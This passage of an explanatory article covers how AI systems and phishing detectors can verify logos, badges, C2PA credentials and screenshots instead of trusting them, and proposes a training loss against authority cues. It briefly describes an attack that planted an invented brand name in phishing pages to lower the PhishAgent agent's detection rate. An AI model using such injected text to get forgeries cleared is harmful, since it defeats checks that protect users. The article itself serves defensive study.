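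Models may already give text in images lower priority. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that a vision-language model was 2 to 300 times less likely to act on instructions in an image than on the same instructions as typed text. The proposed explanation is that developers mainly use typed examples to teach models to follow instructions. The paper uses this difference as a defence, converting untrusted text into an image before the model reads it.

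Ranking instructions by priority doesn't determine which claims a model should believe. A model could correctly refuse an order printed under a newspaper's logo and still accept a false story printed under the same logo.

### A training objective for authority cues

Counterfactual pairs could train a model as well as test it. The developer would penalise the model when its answer changes because of an irrelevant cue, and when its answer fails to change after the evidence does. One way to write this is

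L = L(answer) + λ (s₁ − s₂)² + μ max(0, m − (s₃ − s₄))

Each s is the log-odds of a Yes answer. The pages for s₁ and s₂ differ only in a cue that is irrelevant to the question. The pages for s₃ and s₄ differ in content evidence or verified origin, which is stronger for s₃, and m is the smallest acceptable difference between s₃ and s₄. L(answer) is the usual training error on questions with known answers, and λ and μ weight the two penalties.

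Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding a shoe company's logo to an article raises the log-odds that its claim is true from 0.4 to 1.4. The first penalty is 1², or 1. If a successful check of the publisher's signature raises the log-odds that the outlet published the article from 1.5 to 2.0, and m is 3, the second penalty is 3 − 0.5, or 2.5. Without the second penalty and L(answer), a model could avoid the first penalty by giving every page the same answer.

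Training would need to pair the same two pages with different questions. Swapping one newspaper's logo for another's shouldn't change the answer to "Does this article name its sources?", but it may change the answer to "Did Reuters publish this?" For the second question, neither penalty would apply to the logo. The model would learn how much weight to give the logo from L(answer), the usual training error, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

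The learned weight would therefore depend on how many forgeries the training data contained. If forgers later copied the logo more widely, the model would give it too much weight until someone retrained the model or told it about the change.

As in the full test described earlier, the model would have to receive the result of a signature check separately from the image, and some pages should contain a drawn imitation of that result.

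This objective is a proposal, and no published study appears to have trained a vision-language model on authority cues this way. Parts of it have worked elsewhere. Defense-Prefix penalises unnecessary changes to CLIP's answers, and RIO-Bench pairs different questions with the same scene. Sansoterra and colleagues found that their improvement came from conflicts in the training examples, not merely from added images, which supports including pages whose logo and content conflict.

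A test of the proposal should use outlets, badges and page designs absent from the training data, and include genuine pages as well as edited ones. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to recognise the developer's editing could appear to weigh cues correctly.

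## How can a system check a logo or badge instead of trusting it?

A system can treat a logo or badge as a claim about who made something, then compare that claim with a record the forger doesn't control. Phishing detectors already do this by recognising the brand on a login page and checking whether the page's web address belongs to that brand. A screenshot of a news article takes more steps to check, because the image has no reliable address of its own.

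### Matching a logo to a web address

A phishing page imitates a real organisation's site to collect passwords or bank details. It has to show visitors whose site it is pretending to be, but it usually can't use that organisation's address. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, express the resulting test as a rule:

flag page w if b(w) ≠ none and domain(w) ∉ D(b)

Here b(w) is the brand that the page presents, and D(b) is the set of that brand's genuine addresses.

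Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) built Phishpedia, a detector that applies this test to logos. Suppose that a message links to the invented address paypal-refunds.example, where PayPal's logo appears above a password box. Phishpedia opens the page in an isolated browser and takes a screenshot. One network finds the logo, and another turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which Phishpedia compares with the vectors of known logos using cosine similarity. If the best match is a PayPal logo with a similarity of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.83, Phishpedia looks up PayPal's addresses. The page's address doesn't match paypal.com, so Phishpedia flags the page.

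A more accurate copy of the logo makes the page easier to catch, though also more convincing to a reader who trusts logos. The method works because it takes the address from the browser's connection, not from the picture.

The rule passes any page whose brand the detector doesn't recognise. If the best similarity had been 0.80, the fake PayPal page would have passed.

A page can also show a brand's logo without claiming to belong to the brand, as when a blog puts Facebook's logo on a button for sharing articles. PhishIntention, a successor to Phishpedia, therefore checks whether the page asks for login details. Liu, Lin and colleagues report in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* that it found about as many real phishing pages as the best competing detector and raised 139 false alarms, compared with that detector's 1,033.

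### From a fixed list to live search

Phishpedia's list covered 181 brands. In its developers' test, Phishpedia caught 87.1% of about 29,500 phishing pages, and 98.2% of its warnings were correct. Checking a page took 0.19 seconds, plus nearly two seconds for the screenshot.

Those results imply that it flagged about 1.6% of genuine pages. Half of the pages in the test were phishing, but if only one in 1,000 were, about 95% of its warnings would be false alarms.

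Lists of brands also go out of date. Li and colleagues compared two collections of phishing pages gathered a few years apart. Only 118 of the 391 brands in the later collection had appeared in the earlier one. The industries changed much less, and banks, telephone companies and postal services remained common targets. The researchers used this pattern to select about 20,000 likely targets from Wikidata, a public database. When their detector can't match a logo, it uses a language model to find a brand's name in the page's text.

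Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PhishAgent*, added live web search. PhishAgent searches for the page's address and for the brand, then combines the results with the KnowPhish list. The researchers compared the stages of the method on 4,000 pages, half of them phishing. Their precision figures imply the false-alarm rates in the third column:

| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Genuine pages flagged | Time per page |
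|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia, original list | 36.8% | 0.3% | 0.26 s |
| Phishpedia, KnowPhish list | 71.4% | 1.1% | 0.19 s |
| KnowPhish's own detector | 85.0% | 0.9% | 1.49 s |
| PhishAgent | 97.1% | 4.9% | 2.25 s |

PhishAgent caught the most phishing, but it flagged about five times as many genuine pages as KnowPhish's detector. Without live search, it would have flagged about 31% of genuine pages, and its accuracy would have fallen from 96.10% to 81.58%. Search evidently helps mainly by finding genuine addresses that are missing from the list.

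Search also helped with local brands. On 1,000 pages from web traffic in Singapore, PhishAgent caught 93.2% of the phishing pages, compared with 31.2% for KnowPhish's detector.

### Later tests

Phishpedia did much worse in independent tests than in its developers' own. Ji, Lee and colleagues ran it on 451,514 real phishing pages in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024, revised 2025). It caught 61.0% of them, and 70.5% after the researchers added newer versions of the brands' logos. It also flagged 16.2% of 2,500 snapshots of genuine sites, often because it wrongly matched an unlisted brand to one on its list. The snapshots came from only 100 sites, so the false-alarm rate is imprecise.

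General-purpose models can do much of this work without a list. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave models the address, code and screenshot of 19,131 phishing pages and 243 genuine ones. The models could answer that they were uncertain. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a "genuine" verdict, which is the third column divided by the second:

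| Detector | Phishing called genuine | Genuine called genuine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95% | 74.9% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.84% | 89.3% | 31 |
| Phishpedia | 64.55% | 97.5% | 1.5 |

If a page had an even chance of being genuine, a "genuine" verdict would raise that chance to 98.7% with GPT-4.1 but only 60% with Phishpedia. GPT-4.1 achieved this partly by answering "uncertain" for 22.2% of the genuine pages. It took about 5.3 seconds a page, compared with 1.1 for Phishpedia. Given only a screenshot, the commercial models named the brand correctly 93% to 95% of the time, so they can do the first step of the matching method for most of the brands tested.

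Agents can also choose what to investigate. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that inspects pages, follows links, searches the web and reuses its records of similar cases. It took 4.46 seconds per link in tests. Amazon uses it on about 60,000 suspicious links a week, where it catches 91.44% of the phishing. Its scores on two public collections imply that it flagged about 12% and 28% of the genuine pages. Its developers accept more false alarms because a separate service reviews the warnings, but someone deciding whether to believe a news page may have no such second check.

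A detector can also classify a website from a screenshot, without checking its address. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for a detector trained on over 20,000 screenshots, though it can't detect phishing that doesn't imitate a brand. It would also miss an exact copy of a login page.

### Pages without a matching logo

Matching logos also fails when a forger leaves the logo out or draws it badly. In *PHISHGEN*, published in October 2026, Ji, Kim and colleagues had 14 language models write imitations of login pages for Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of the 28,121 valid pages. Software found the right logo on 18.2% of them and the brand's name on 84.4%. Phishpedia caught 86.5% of the Amazon pages written by GPT-4.1, which usually reproduced Amazon's logo.

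The logo count is probably too low. The software found no Wells Fargo logos, even on pages from 19 real phishing kits (ready-made packages that criminals use). Phishpedia recognised nine of those 19. Across all four brands, it flagged 34 of 64 real kits, or 53.1%.

Many of the generated pages were also poor imitations. People rated a sample of them 2.02 out of 5 for similarity to the real sites, so a page that Phishpedia missed might not have fooled a visitor. Still, the results support checking brand names in text as well as logos. A forged story that credits Reuters only in text needs the same check as one with the Reuters logo.

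### What a signed file can establish

A provenance credential lets a system check a file wherever it comes from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. As C2PA (2025) explains, a credential contains statements about the file, a claim that connects them to a signer, and the signature. One required statement ties the credential to the file, typically through a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. In simplified form, the file passes if

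Verify(K, claim, signature) = true and hash(file now) = hash(signed file)

where K is the signer's public key. If someone changes a headline in a signed image, the hashes no longer match. If they replace the stored hash as well, the signature no longer fits, and they can't make a new one without the signer's private key.

A forger could remove the credential and sign the file with a different key under a newspaper's name. To catch this, the checker also looks for a certificate from an authority on a trusted list. Under C2PA's technical standard, *Content Credentials*, validation includes checking the time-stamp, confirming that the authority has not revoked the certificate, and checking the credentials of any earlier files used to make this one.

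The signer may be a camera or an editing program, and its signature would not show who published the file. *Identity Assertion* describes an additional signature that connects a named person or organisation to the file. To confirm that Reuters published a picture, a system needs a signature that belongs to Reuters.

A valid signature, like a confirmed masthead, shows where content came from, but not whether it is true. C2PA states that credentials show whether the recorded history is intact and comes from a trusted signer, but not whether that history is true. For example, a photographer can sign an unaltered picture of a staged scene.

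A screenshot normally loses the credential, because it is a new file made from the pixels on the screen. An invisible watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance, may survive and lead back to a stored credential. The system then has to compare the screenshot with the signed original, because a picture with one altered digit might still lead to the same credential. Signing the screenshot wouldn't help, because someone can take a properly signed screenshot of a forged page.

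Anyone can draw the credential icon, so a system should look for the signed data and give the icon no weight.

### Email logos and account badges

Some marks are more reliable because a system checks identity outside the image. Brand Indicators for Message Identification, or BIMI, is a standard for showing an organisation's logo beside its emails. The receiving mail service first checks that the message comes from the domain in the sender's address, then fetches the logo that the domain's owner has published. Some services also require a certificate showing that the organisation has a right to the logo, often because it is a registered trademark. The mail program displays the logo outside the message. A logo pasted into the message has not passed these checks.

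The certificate matters because a forger can register a lookalike domain and send properly authenticated email from it. Without a check on the logo, the forger could publish PayPal's logo for that domain.

A system can check an account badge by reading the account name in a screenshot and looking it up on the platform to see whether the account exists, what kind of badge it has and whether it published the post. A real badge confirms only what the platform checks, which may be no more than a phone number.

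| Mark | What the system checks | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logo on a website | The page's address against the brand's known addresses | The page is on one of the brand's domains |
| C2PA credential | The signature, certificate and file hash | The signer's key signed this exact file |
| Email logo under BIMI | The sender's domain and its published logo | The message has the domain's authorisation |
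| Account badge | The platform's own records | The account currently holds that badge |

For a screenshot, the system has to find the relevant record again.

### Checking a screenshot with no metadata

For a screenshot of a news article, the system has to leave the image, much as professional fact-checkers leave a page:

1. Read the outlet, headline, date, author and a distinctive sentence from the image.
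2. Find the outlet's genuine address in a maintained list, without relying on the address in the image.
3. Search that site for the headline and sentence, then look for archived copies.
4. Compare the wording, date and pictures with any article found.
5. Report the article as confirmed, altered or unconfirmed, with a link to the evidence.

Suppose a screenshot shows a *Tagesschau* report that the German chancellor has resigned. If the programme's site has an article with the same date and photograph, but the headline there says that the chancellor denied resigning, the system should report that the screenshot has been altered. If the system finds no matching article, it should report "unconfirmed", because a failed search doesn't prove forgery.

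A failed search is stronger evidence of forgery when the search usually finds genuine articles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 90% of a large newspaper's articles and wrongly matches 2% of forgeries. A failed search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.10, which lowers a 50% chance that the article is genuine to 9%. If the search finds only 40% of a small paper's articles, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.98, and the chance falls only to 38%. A useful report would therefore include how complete the outlet's searchable archive is.

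PhishAgent and MemoPhishAgent are the closest tested examples of this approach. Their results suggest that a check with a few searches can take two to five seconds. Their accuracy may not carry over to news articles, because they judge live websites and don't compare an article's text and date with an original. A direct test would need genuine, altered, invented and deleted articles, and should report errors and the time and money each check takes.

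The agent must also treat text in the screenshot as unverified. Cao and colleagues added the words "The official webpage of MobrisPremier", an invented brand, to the code and screenshots of phishing pages. PhishAgent's detection rate fell from 93.2% to 89.4%. It fell to 70.8% when they removed the step that re-examines the screenshot if the brand can't be found. The attack works by exploiting a rule that treats pages with unknown brands as harmless. If the agent answered "unconfirmed" when it couldn't find a source, an attacker couldn't get a page cleared by inventing one.

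### When the check itself goes wrong

A web search can return the forgery instead of the original. PhishAgent treats a page as probably genuine if its address appears in the search results, since most phishing pages disappear before search engines list them. A fake news site that stays online for months could pass this test. When checking a screenshot, a system should accept only a result at the outlet's known address as confirmation of publication, since other sites may have copied a forgery.

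Even a genuine domain may not show who wrote a page. Anyone can publish on sites.google.com, for example, so a page there isn't necessarily Google's. The system has to identify the particular account or section that the organisation controls.

A hacked account is harder to detect because the post really is on the account and the platform's records confirm it. For an important announcement, the system could look for the same statement on the organisation's website, which the attacker may not control. A stolen signing key causes a similar problem until its owner notices and the authority revokes the certificate.

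A genuine screenshot can look fake if the outlet has since deleted the article. An archived copy from the outlet's own address can show that the article existed, but the outlet may have deleted it because it was wrong. The system should also look for a correction or retraction, and report that separately from whether the outlet published the article.

Small publishers may have no credentials. If only 5% of genuine files from such publishers carried one, and no forgeries did, a missing credential would lower the chance that a file was genuine from 50% to 49%. For a publisher that signed 95% of its files, it would lower the chance from 50% to about 5%, but only if the credential had not been lost before the file reached the system. Neither figure applies to a screenshot, which would normally lack the credential whether the original was genuine or forged.
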